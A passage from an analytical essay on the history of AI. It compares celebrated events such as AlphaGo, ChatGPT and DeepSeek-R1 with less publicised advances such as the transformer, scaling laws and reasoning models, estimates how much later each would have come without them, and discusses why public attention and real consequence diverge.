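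In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, and a later program, MuZero, learned games without being told the rules.

AlphaGo's direct effect on what AI could do was narrow, since a program that plays Go can't do much else. Both editions of the AI Index caution that results on such specific tasks don't show whether a system can generalise. AlphaGo's broader technical contribution was to show that a program can surpass the best humans by reinforcement learning when it has a clear measure of success, which in Go is who won. Reasoning models learn from correct answers in much the same way.

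Reasoning models took less from AlphaGo's methods. DeepSeek's researchers tried a similar tree search for R1 but couldn't get it to work at scale, because a piece of text can continue in many more ways than a game of Go and they struggled to train a network that could judge a half-finished answer. AlphaGo may still have kept people and money in reinforcement learning during the eight years before o1, though this effect is hard to measure. A year after the match, MIT Technology Review (2017) put reinforcement learning at the top of its breakthrough list.

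AlphaGo's effect through publicity is easier to see. Shoham and colleagues reported that the share of popular articles mentioning AI that were positive rose from 12% in January 2016, before the match, to 30% in July, after it. Mentions of AI in the US Congress and in the British and Canadian parliaments also rose steeply from 2016. But technology companies had been talking about AI more on their earnings calls since 2015, so interest was already growing, and these counts don't separate the effect of AlphaGo from that of other AI news.

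The largest claims concern China, where people have played Go for thousands of years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* describes the match as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top player. Beijing blocked live coverage, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

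China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan on 20 July 2017, according to the introduction to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The government aimed to match the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* gives the 2020 output target for the core AI industry as 150 billion yuan, a tenfold increase in three years.

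Much of the evidence that AlphaGo caused the plan comes from one New York Times article. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, CNAS (2017) and Axios all rely on it. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government told the newspaper that the Go defeats played a role, which is a much weaker claim than calling the defeats a Sputnik moment.

The Chinese government was also interested in AI before the match. Shoham and colleagues trace a series of national initiatives back to 2014, including a July 2015 programme with specific aims for computer vision and language processing. The Future of Humanity Institute found evidence that Chinese officials used American AI strategy as a reference point. The Obama administration had published a national research strategy in October 2016, which could have prompted China's plan just as easily as the match could.

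In *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee writes that Chinese venture capitalists responded to the plan and supplied 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, passing their American counterparts for the first time. But the plan came out in late July, so it can't explain deals from the first half of the year. Worldwide investment in AI start-ups was growing quickly in any case, from $1.3 billion in 2010 to $40.4 billion in 2018, according to *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019).

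AlphaGo probably made China's plan more urgent, and perhaps more ambitious. It seems unlikely that China would have gone without one for long.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which descended from GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it to be useful in conversation using people's preferences between answers, much as it had trained InstructGPT, announced that January.

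InstructGPT was arguably a larger technical step than ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. The public took little notice. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. Although he worked for a competitor of OpenAI, the history supports his claim.

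The main novelty was a chat window that anyone could use without paying or programming. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. That month Microsoft, which had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February. The AI Index's 2024 edition shows that private funding for generative AI rose about eightfold in 2023, to $25 billion. Total private investment in AI fell that year, so some of the money must have moved from other kinds of AI.

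ChatGPT clearly changed what companies did next. Its effect on what AI could do is harder to establish, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, the next big advance, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the ECI. ChatGPT's original model has no score, but a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023 scores 113.0. The 13-point difference equals about two years of progress at the rate of the non-reasoning models that followed, and ChatGPT's popularity can't have caused any of it. If the publicity sped up technical progress, the effect must have come later, as companies spent the new money on chips and training runs.

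### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later NVIDIA's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its value by nearly $600 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's US chart for free apps. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase others had used for AlphaGo.

Investors worried that if a Chinese company could build a leading model cheaply, companies would need fewer expensive chips. The cost they had in mind, about $5.6 million, covered only the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model on which R1 was built. It excluded research, staff, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek had published the figure in late December, and the market had barely reacted.

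R1 was very good, but it wasn't the best model available:

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 141.5 | 138.6–142.8 |

On its release day, R1 had the second-highest score in Epoch AI's data, 3 points below o1. The two models' intervals do not quite overlap. Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models reached R1's score of 139.7 in mid-November 2024, so R1 was about two months behind the trend.

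A score leaves out price, which also affects how consequential a development is. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. These prices don't show what each company spent to run its model, but they matter to customers. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and published its training method, so other developers could build on both. The low price and open release changed what developers could do, and that had little to do with the fall in share prices.

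The market reaction to R1 on 27 January didn't last, and it was a poor guide to what followed. The largest American technology companies raised their spending on data centres in 2025, and in July NVIDIA became the first company worth $4 trillion.

### Did the celebrated events matter more?

There is a good argument that the celebrated events mattered, mostly because they attracted money. Large models are expensive, and a better method achieves little if nobody pays to use it at scale. When ChatGPT appeared, the transformer had been public for more than five years and the scaling laws for almost three. Laboratories had used both, but on budgets that look small today. ChatGPT showed that hundreds of millions of people wanted the product, and investors then paid for much larger training runs.

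Without ChatGPT, much of that money might have come later, delaying the models that depended on it. Those probably include reasoning models, which start from an expensive pre-trained model. If the delay would have been long enough, ChatGPT was a turning point, however ordinary its technology was.

This argument is weakest on how long the delay would have lasted. Anywhere from a few months to two or three years seems possible. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, several laboratories had built models of GPT-3's size by 2022, and GPT-4 was ready for release. Spending was already rising, and another popular product could have set off the same rush.

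It is possible to put part of the comparison on one scale. A more efficient method and a bigger budget both increase the effective compute behind a model:

effective compute = efficiency of the method × compute bought

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute in the largest training runs would have quadrupled every year with or without ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT brought the whole schedule forward by *t* years. At any given date, laboratories would then have 4^*t* times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. The transformer's gain at 2017 compute levels was about 77 by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. To match it, ChatGPT would need

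*t* = ln 77 / ln 4 ≈ 3.1 years

It would need only about 1.4 years to match Ho and colleagues' much lower estimate of 7.2. So the answer depends on two numbers. Researchers' estimates of one differ by a factor of ten, and nobody has measured the other. The calculation also overstates the transformer's contribution by assuming that no other good design would have taken its place.

The formula also makes credit hard to divide, because the two effects multiply. If a method makes training 50 times more efficient and publicity makes budgets 50 times larger, effective compute rises 2,500-fold. Removing either one would eliminate 98% of that compute, so either could be given nearly all the credit.

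Much of what the celebrated events changed can't be measured on this scale, because nobody can convert a national AI plan, or a hundred million people using a chatbot, into a multiple of training compute. The quiet developments come out well ahead on capability. AlphaGo's gains were mostly confined to games, ChatGPT added little to the technology it used, and R1 was a cheaper version of something OpenAI already had. The celebrated events are as far ahead on publicity. Someone who mainly wants to explain why models became so capable will rank the transformer above ChatGPT, but the reverse order is reasonable for explaining why governments and companies reorganised themselves around AI.

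## Would these developments have happened anyway?

The 2017 transformer paper was a turning point only if, without it, AI would have developed clearly differently or clearly later, however widely developers use the transformer. The same standard applies to ChatGPT. The test is how long everyone else, working from what they knew at the time, would have taken to produce something about as good if the paper or product had never appeared. Every answer is a judgement, because nobody can rerun history.

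### How often people discover the same thing twice

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) names two preconditions: the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

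In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that only one person seems to have made. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries, for example, were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again. Usually, though, rivals stop once they hear of a discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke sums up Merton's view of single discoveries as "forestalled multiples". If that is right, we learn little from the fact that nobody reinvented the transformer after June 2017, since nobody had any reason to.

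The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. The writer Brian Potter also found multiple invention "extremely common" in a study excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025). He suggests that important problems attract many people, who draw on the same materials and techniques and so arrive at similar solutions.

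The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous cases can't show how common it is, so he looked for studies that also cover ordinary research. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that another group reaches the result first on about 2.5% of projects, and for protein structures the figure is 2.9%. Disputes over US patents imply a rate of only 0.02%.

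A simple formula turns such rates into delays. If other people have the same chance *p* of making a discovery each year, the chance that nobody has made it after *T* years is

(1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p*, the yearly chance that someone rediscovers a lost discovery, is 2–3%, the discovery has a 54–67% chance of still being missing after 20 years. If *p* is 10%, that chance falls to 12%, and half of all lost discoveries reappear within about seven years. The typical delay is one year only if *p* is 50%.

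Rates that high are plausible only where many groups want the same thing. In the protein data, the most popular target attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy concludes that the fragile discoveries are those that look important only in retrospect, because few people are searching for them.

In judging whether these developments would have happened anyway, the attention that matters is that of researchers. Many specialists may be working on a problem the public has never heard of, so a development that nobody hailed did not necessarily come from a neglected problem.

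In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined 12,564 highly cited papers that seemed to have displaced an earlier paper, and counted a multiple discovery whenever two or more papers displaced the same predecessor. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. The study adds less than its size suggests, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and because the data exclude conference papers, where most AI research appears. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects this kind of citation measure altogether.

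### The transformer

Many groups were working on machine translation in 2017, and most of the transformer's parts already existed. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to a recurrent translation system in 2014. In 2016 a Google team that included Jakob Uszkoreit, who later co-wrote the transformer paper, used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The remaining step was to make such a system generate text.

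On 8 May 2017, five weeks before the transformer preprint, Facebook researchers led by Jonas Gehring published a translation system that replaced the recurrent network with convolutions. A convolution calculates each word's new vector from a few neighbouring words, and stacking layers lets each vector draw on more distant words. Like the transformer, the system could process all the words of a training sentence in parallel, and its decoder used attention. An ensemble of these models held the English-to-German record that the transformer broke.

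Robert Fogel compared railways with canals, and the equivalent comparison here is between the transformer and Facebook's convolutional design. The transformer's benefit is then its advantage over convolutions, which was much smaller than its advantage over LSTMs. On English-to-German translation, a single Facebook model scored 25.2, while the smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the compute. On English-to-French, the bigger transformer scored at least half a point higher than Facebook's model with less than a sixth of the compute.

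Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months. At that rate, a compute-equivalent gain of *g* is worth 8.4 × log₂(*g*) months of progress:

| Transformer compared with | Gain | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's design, English to German | 2.9 | 13 |
| Facebook's design, English to French | 6.5 | 23 |
| Other designs, Ho and colleagues | 7.2 | 24 |
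| LSTM at 2017 compute, Gundlach and colleagues | 77 | 53 |

The two Facebook rows understate the transformers' advantage, because they compare only compute and the transformers also translated better. Convolutional models might also have fallen further behind at larger sizes, since they need more steps to link two distant words.

The conversion is also shaky because it assumes that other methods would have kept improving at the usual rate without the transformer, which contributed to that rate. Ho and colleagues tried to check this by removing all transformers from their data. The remaining models gave a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as in the full data, but the estimate was so uncertain that it was consistent with no progress at all.

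Researchers were also working on recurrent networks that could train in parallel. An LSTM has to go word by word because it passes each hidden state through a non-linear function before calculating the next one. Suppose the update is linear instead:

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

Two updates in a row then combine into a single update of the same form:

*h*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

A chip can combine many neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so process 1,024 words in about ten rounds. In November 2016, a Salesforce team published a recurrent design that did most of its computation in parallel. In September 2017, Eric Martin and Chris Cundy described how to train linear recurrent networks with this pairwise method.

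Modern versions of this idea work very well. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can be trained in parallel. They did 672 training runs on models with 80 million to 7 billion weights. xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute, across almost five orders of magnitude. Its recurrent layers need less compute than attention on long texts, so the same amount of compute can train a bigger model. Gundlach and colleagues left xLSTM out of their comparison.

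One of xLSTM's developers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM, and several of the researchers work for a company that develops xLSTM, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable. Like a transformer, xLSTM alternates its main layers with small conventional networks, and it benefits from years of experience in training transformers. Its results show that recurrent networks can compete at this scale, but they leave open whether anyone could have built a competitive one in 2018.

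Recurrent networks have to store the text in a fixed-size hidden state before the question arrives, and average loss can also hide this old weakness. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a formal task that is easy for a mixture of recurrent and attention layers but hard for either kind alone. Developers already sell such mixtures, which commonly use one attention layer in every eight, according to *M²RNN* (2026). *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the attention layers still retrieve information from the text. Without the 2017 paper, the best models would therefore probably still have come to use attention, though perhaps in fewer layers.

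Noam Shazeer told an NVIDIA audience in 2024 that the industrial revolution could have run on steam engines, but with more pain. His comparison suggests that AI could have advanced without transformers, though with more difficulty. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he doesn't think we would be here now without them. Both men could be right, since AI could have reached the same point later without transformers.

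A design about as good would probably have appeared six months to two years later, and the best guess is about a year. The main reason this estimate might be too short is that the field could have found convolutions good enough and spent several years improving them.

### Scaling laws

People had been fitting curves to the errors of learning systems for decades, and a group at Bell Labs used such curves in the early 1990s to predict performance with more data. The closest precursor to OpenAI's work came from the Chinese company Baidu, where Joel Hestness and colleagues showed in December 2017 that error falls as a power law with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better model designs lowered the curve but didn't seem to change its slope.

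In September 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, mostly at MIT, fitted a formula that predicted a model's error from its size and the amount of data. It had the same mathematical form as DeepMind's 2022 formula. They also used small models to predict the errors of larger ones, four months before OpenAI did so in its preprint.

Kaplan and colleagues added training compute as a variable, advice on how to divide a compute budget, and tests over a much wider range. They also worked at a laboratory that was ready to spend millions of dollars on the result. Their advice to increase data more slowly than model size turned out to be wrong. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had earlier found that data should grow faster than model size. If laboratories had followed that finding instead, they might have avoided some of the oversized models of 2020 to 2022.

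The two groups weren't completely separate. Dario Amodei first noticed the benefit of bigger models during his early work on speech recognition at Baidu. That makes this a poor example of independent discovery, although people at more than one organization had the idea.

Other companies were also building larger models without OpenAI's formulas. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in February 2019. Google's T5 reached 11 billion that October, and Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion in February 2020, only weeks after the scaling preprint and so too soon to be a response to it. From GPT-2 to Microsoft's model, the record grew about 11-fold in a year. Continuing at that pace, it would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in

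ln(175/17) / ln(17/1.5) ≈ 0.96 years

or around the end of January 2021. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, eight months earlier.

This trend is based on only two data points, and such growth gets harder to sustain as each model costs more than the last, especially without a formula that predicts a return. In our judgement, someone else would have published a comparable formula within a year, and a model of GPT-3's size would have come 6 to 18 months later than it did.

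### Reasoning models

The basic recipe for reasoning models was public by March 2022, when Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google described a method called STaR. They had a model with 6 billion weights write out its reasoning for many problems, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. On a test of common sense, the trained model did nearly as well as a model 30 times its size, but it solved only about 11% of primary-school mathematics problems.

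Few models in 2022 succeeded often enough to learn much in this way. The idea came more than two years before o1, but it needed better pre-trained models to become important, which is Merton's point about preconditions.

Not every promising precursor led to the eventual method. In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a checker on 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. Using it to pick the best of many attempts, they solved 78% of a sample of difficult competition problems. DeepSeek's researchers later tried rewarding individual steps for R1 and found that it wasn't worth the trouble.

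DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the training algorithm it later used for R1, in a February 2024 paper on a model called DeepSeekMath, seven months before o1-preview. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, using rewards that still came from a neural network, raised that model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was useful but gave little reason to expect the advances that followed.

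On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot had used reinforcement learning without tree search or rewards for individual steps. It reported a score of 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, close to R1's 79.8%. The timing may be comparable to that of the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent hours before Elisha Gray.

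Unlike Bell and Gray, who had no working telephone to look at, DeepSeek and Moonshot had known about o1 for four months. OpenAI hid the details, but knowing that the approach worked would have greatly helped anyone deciding whether to spend months on it. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. That is fast enough to suggest that DeepSeek had already begun work when o1-preview came out, but it isn't independent discovery in Merton's sense.

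Without o1, DeepSeek would still have had its algorithm and, from December 2024, a pre-trained model strong enough to learn from it. Google and Anthropic were also interested in reasoning. An equivalent would probably have appeared three months to a year later, with six months as the best guess. This is the shortest delay of the three main cases and the one whose evidence is closest in time.

### ChatGPT

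ChatGPT also had several precursors. Google had demonstrated its conversational model LaMDA in 2021. Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in the US in August 2022. Character.AI, which Shazeer had co-founded after leaving Google, opened its chatbots to the public that September. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude but hadn't released it.

Free chat windows connected to language models existed before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but none of them set off a rush of investment. This makes ChatGPT harder to assess than a technical method. A rival laboratory can measure whether its model matches another, but nobody knows how to predict which product will attract 100 million people. ChatGPT probably owed much of its success to being more useful for everyday tasks than earlier chatbots, though timing and luck may also have contributed.

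The strongest reason to expect a short delay is that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4. The company would surely have released it in some form during 2023, and a much better model that was easy to use would have had a good chance of attracting the same attention. The rush would probably have started six to nine months later, though the delay could have been as long as two years if companies had kept selling their models mainly to programmers.

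The transformer, the celebrated event, therefore compares fairly well with the quiet ones. If the compute in the largest training runs was quadrupling every year, as in the earlier comparison with ChatGPT, a delay of six to nine months would have left laboratories with a half to a third of the compute at any given date. The transformer's advantage over Facebook's design was larger, a factor of about three to six. That lead is much smaller than a comparison with LSTMs suggests, and rivals would have closed some of it within a year or two.

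### A dated event or a longer process?

If a year counts as "clearly later", the transformer paper is a borderline turning point, with a stronger case than any other single event here. The scaling-law preprint and the release of o1 probably don't qualify, and ChatGPT qualifies only if the longer estimates of the delay without it are right.

There is a stronger case that longer processes made a difference. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers moved from models that read text one word at a time to models that process it in parallel with attention. Between 2017 and 2022, laboratories learned to predict the benefit of larger models and started paying for them. Between 2022 and 2025, they learned to train models on problems with checkable answers. If any of these changes had not happened, today's models would be very different or would not exist yet.

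This answer may be too easy, because anything passes the test if it is defined broadly enough. "Research on neural networks" was certainly indispensable, but calling it a turning point explains nothing. The three processes are at least specific. Each lasted only a few years, involved several groups, and changed what developers did in a way outsiders can check.

Delays can also add up when one development depends on another. Reasoning models needed strong pre-trained models, which needed large budgets and a design that made good use of them. If each step had been delayed by the best-guess amount and had to wait for the previous one, the total delay would have been about two to three years. The actual delay would have been shorter because people worked on several steps at once. Still, three events that each fall near or below the line could together have made a clear difference.

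Apart from any delay, it can also matter who makes an advance first. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built GPT-1 on it within a year. If a company had instead found an equivalent in 2018 and kept it secret, it might have held a lead for some time, and the industry could look quite different today even if the industry's models were just as good.

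## Why do hailed events and consequential events diverge?

In June 2017 nobody could have reported that Google researchers had just published the design behind ChatGPT, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that history is full of such "narrative sentences," which describe an event by referring to a later one.

Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who learns of everything the moment it happens and writes it all down. The philosophy paper *What did Danto show?* discusses one of his examples, the Thirty Years War. A perfect chronicle of 1618 would record the revolt in Prague that set off the fighting, but it couldn't record that a thirty-year war had begun. The chronicler would also have treated Isaac Newton's birth as just another birth. *Danto's Dialectic* interprets him as holding that only people who come later can have this kind of knowledge.

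If Danto was right, people can miss an event's importance without being careless or badly informed. *What did Danto show?* accepts his basic argument but considers its practical importance negligible, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. It also discusses a second reason for waiting, that observers may lack the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours examining the rocks of a Welsh valley without noticing the marks glaciers had left all around him.

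Much of the transformer's importance was still undecided in 2017, because it depended on how much companies would later spend on language models. But it was already true that the transformer's advantage grew with size, and a laboratory could have discovered this with bigger experiments. Danto's argument applies only to what was still undecided, and it doesn't show how often people judge importance correctly in practice.

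### A test on two million diplomatic cables

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Predicting History*, using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians compiled the official record of US foreign policy for those years and included 1,723 of the cables, or about one in 1,130. The researchers treated each cable as an event and counted it as historically important if the historians had included it.

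They also needed to know how important each cable had seemed at the time. Every cable carried labels, such as those marking it as secret or meant for the president or secretary of state. Historians on the team picked 22 such details and gave each a positive or negative weight. A label for top-level attention raised a cable's score, and one for routine administration lowered it.

A cable counts as flagged if its score is above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians later chose, and recall is the share of chosen cables that the score had flagged. The F1 score combines them:

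F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect predictor gets 1. The researchers first mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others, then kept adding more of the others:

| Other cables for each chosen one | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 1,132 (the full collection) | 0.05 |

The diplomats' labels were the same throughout, and only the number of unimportant cables changed. The 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because calling every cable historic would give 0.67 in the balanced sample. In the full collection, the cables with the highest scores were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than those with the lowest, though that gap is more than 40 times the average cable's 0.09% chance.

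Risi and colleagues then built a rough substitute for Danto's chronicler. They gave a machine-learning program the full text of the cables as well as all their labels, trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978, and tested it on those from 1979:

| 1979 cables | Importance score | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged and later chosen | 17 (2.2%) | 27 (13.5%) |
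| Chosen but missed | 151 of 168 | 141 of 168 |

The program's F1 was 0.14 on the full set, several times better than the labels' but still poor. This score may slightly understate its performance, because 83 of its 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as cables it correctly identified, and the historians may have left those 83 out to avoid repetition. Counting them as correct would raise the F1 to 0.24.

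One of its misses fits Danto's argument especially well. The program gave almost the lowest score of all the chosen cables to one about a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and labelled as administrative. Historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights, a subject that hardly appears in the rest of the official record for those years.

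The test is somewhat unfair to the diplomats, because marking a cable secret means judging it sensitive, not predicting that historians will care about it. The verdict of history is also less solid than it sounds. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) cites the sociologist Emily Erikson, who wasn't involved in the research, and points out that a few historians made the selection using their own judgement. None of these percentages should be applied directly to AI, but the fall in accuracy as unimportant cases accumulate is more general because it follows from arithmetic.

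### Why rarity produces a gap

Suppose, for illustration, that AI researchers produce 1,000 developments, 10 of them consequential. The public hails 5 of those 10 and misses the other 5. It also hails 5% of the remaining 990, or about 50. Only 5 of the roughly 55 hailed developments, or about 9%, are therefore consequential.

In general, if *b* is the share of developments that are consequential, *h* is the share of those that people hail, and *f* is the share of the others that people hail, then

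share of hailed developments that prove consequential = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Assumption | Hailed developments that prove consequential |
|---|---|
| Original example | 9% |
| People hail all 10 consequential developments | 17% |
| People hail only 1% of the others | 34% |
| 50 developments are consequential instead of 10 | 34% |

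Even if the public hailed every consequential development, five in six of the developments it hailed would be inconsequential. With these numbers, hailing fewer inconsequential developments would help much more than missing fewer consequential ones.

In this example, hailing is still evidence that a development is consequential, though not proof. A hailed development has a 9% chance of being consequential, compared with 0.5% for one that nobody hailed, so it is about 17 times as likely to matter.

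This arithmetic can explain why most hailed developments disappoint, but it assumes that people miss half of the important ones. Those misses need a more specific explanation.

### What makes news

In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Galtung and Ruge proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. Several of them count against a technical paper. A daily newspaper favours events that unfold within a day, have one clear meaning, and result from particular people's actions. It also favours surprises, bad news, and famous people or powerful countries. Galtung and Ruge give the example of a dam, whose construction goes unnoticed until its inauguration.

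They also thought that strength on one factor could make up for weakness on another. No one is to blame for an earthquake, for instance, but it is bad enough to make the news.

These factors were mostly hypotheses. The two researchers tested some of them on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about three foreign crises. In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001) later checked the list against 1,276 lead stories from three British newspapers and found that many were about issues, trends or speculation rather than events. Their own list of ten factors added celebrity, entertainment and good news such as cures. They also reviewed other researchers' suggestions, including that reporters prefer events they can schedule in advance and stories that arrive ready-made as press releases.

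AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol meets nearly all of these conditions. DeepMind announced the date, the opponent was famous, the result surprised people, and anyone could understand who had won. The news about DeepSeek in January 2025 involved an enormous one-day stock market loss and the rivalry between the United States and China. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors whom the public had never heard of, reported a gain of a couple of points on a translation score, and created no obvious loser.

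Lists like these describe the news better than they explain what it leaves out. Researchers who study published stories can't see what editors turned down, and Harcup and O'Neill admit that their list can't explain why so many suitable stories never appear. In a second update, *What is news?* (2016), Harcup and O'Neill add that luck plays a part, for example when a planned story falls through and an editor uses one rejected earlier.

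### Methods and demonstrations

Most people can judge a demonstration, such as a program winning a game or a chatbot writing a poem. A method's value becomes clear only when somebody builds something with it, and by then the credit tends to go to the product. For example, the AI Index's list of milestones included Microsoft's translation system but not the transformer inside it.

The best evidence that presentation matters comes from cases where it changed but the technology hardly did. ChatGPT caused a stir that InstructGPT had not, though the two were trained in much the same way. The underlying model had also improved, so this isn't a clean experiment, but the most obvious difference was the free chat window.

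Investors barely reacted when DeepSeek published V3's low training cost, but the same figure helped cause a panic a month later, when people could see DeepSeek's app at the top of a download chart. The figure itself therefore can't explain why the panic happened when it did.

### Missing pieces

Many methods become important only after other people have done related work. Before the transformer could lead to ChatGPT, researchers had to train it on general text, companies had to pay for much bigger models, and OpenAI had to make those models useful in conversation. The 2022 precursor of reasoning models likewise became important only after pre-trained models got stronger.

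This makes early recognition difficult even for a well-informed person. Suppose someone in 2017 had identified four later steps that the transformer would need and given each an even chance. If the steps were independent, the chance of all four would have been 0.5^4, or about 6%. An editor could reasonably have ignored a development with a 6% chance of changing the world, and would probably have ignored dozens of other papers that led nowhere.

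### Secrecy

The public can't hail a development that a company hasn't disclosed, so it couldn't react to GPT-4 or the scaling laws until OpenAI announced them.

Secrecy does little to explain the main cases. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI published its formulas and launched o1 publicly, though it withheld the training details. Secrecy may matter more for developments that outsiders still don't know about, which are hard to count.

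### Slow change

Pierson (2003), a political scientist, points out that many important social processes unfold slowly, which causes trouble for researchers who explain everything through individuals' strategic choices. He quotes two colleagues who complain that political science has inherited journalism's habit of focusing on the here and now. *Study of policy development* similarly criticises social scientists for taking a "snapshot" view, which shows what particular people did at one moment but hides how things developed.

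AI progress has often been gradual, though fast by most standards. In the two years after o1-preview, the average record-setting model raised the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 2 points. A newspaper that waited for another jump like the 13 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could have missed all of these gains, which together were about twice as large.

Spending on AI has also grown gradually, with each new budget somewhat bigger than the last, so no single budget marks the point at which scale became important. The 2020 scaling laws described this kind of gradual process, which may be one reason they made a poor news story.

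### How the explanations fit the cases

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each explanation helps with each case.

| Explanation | Transformer, 2017 | Scaling laws, 2020 | Reasoning models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak news value | A lot: a technical score and unknown authors | A lot: formulas with no event attached | Little: a famous company launched a product |
| Method without a demonstration | A lot: the public had nothing to try | A lot: GPT-3 came four months later | Little: paying customers could use it |
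| Missing pieces | A lot: general training and bigger budgets came later | Some: somebody had to pay for the larger models | Little for o1, a lot for the 2022 precursor |
| Secrecy | None: Google published the design | Little: OpenAI published the results after finding them | Some: OpenAI hid the training details |
| Slow change | Some: the effects took years | A lot: the finding was about gradual improvement | Some: the largest gains came after the launch |

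Of the three cases, o1 fits the explanations least well and got the most attention, as we would expect if the explanations were right. This is weak support, though, because five flexible explanations can be made to fit almost any three cases. The comparisons involving InstructGPT and DeepSeek are better evidence because in each, most of the facts stayed the same while the public reaction changed.

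News value and the lack of a demonstration seem to explain most of the divergence. They overlap, because a demonstration gives reporters a date, a result and usually a person to interview. The transformer's full effect depended on other developments that were still missing, which helps explain why even specialists who admired it didn't foresee that effect.

### How common is late recognition?

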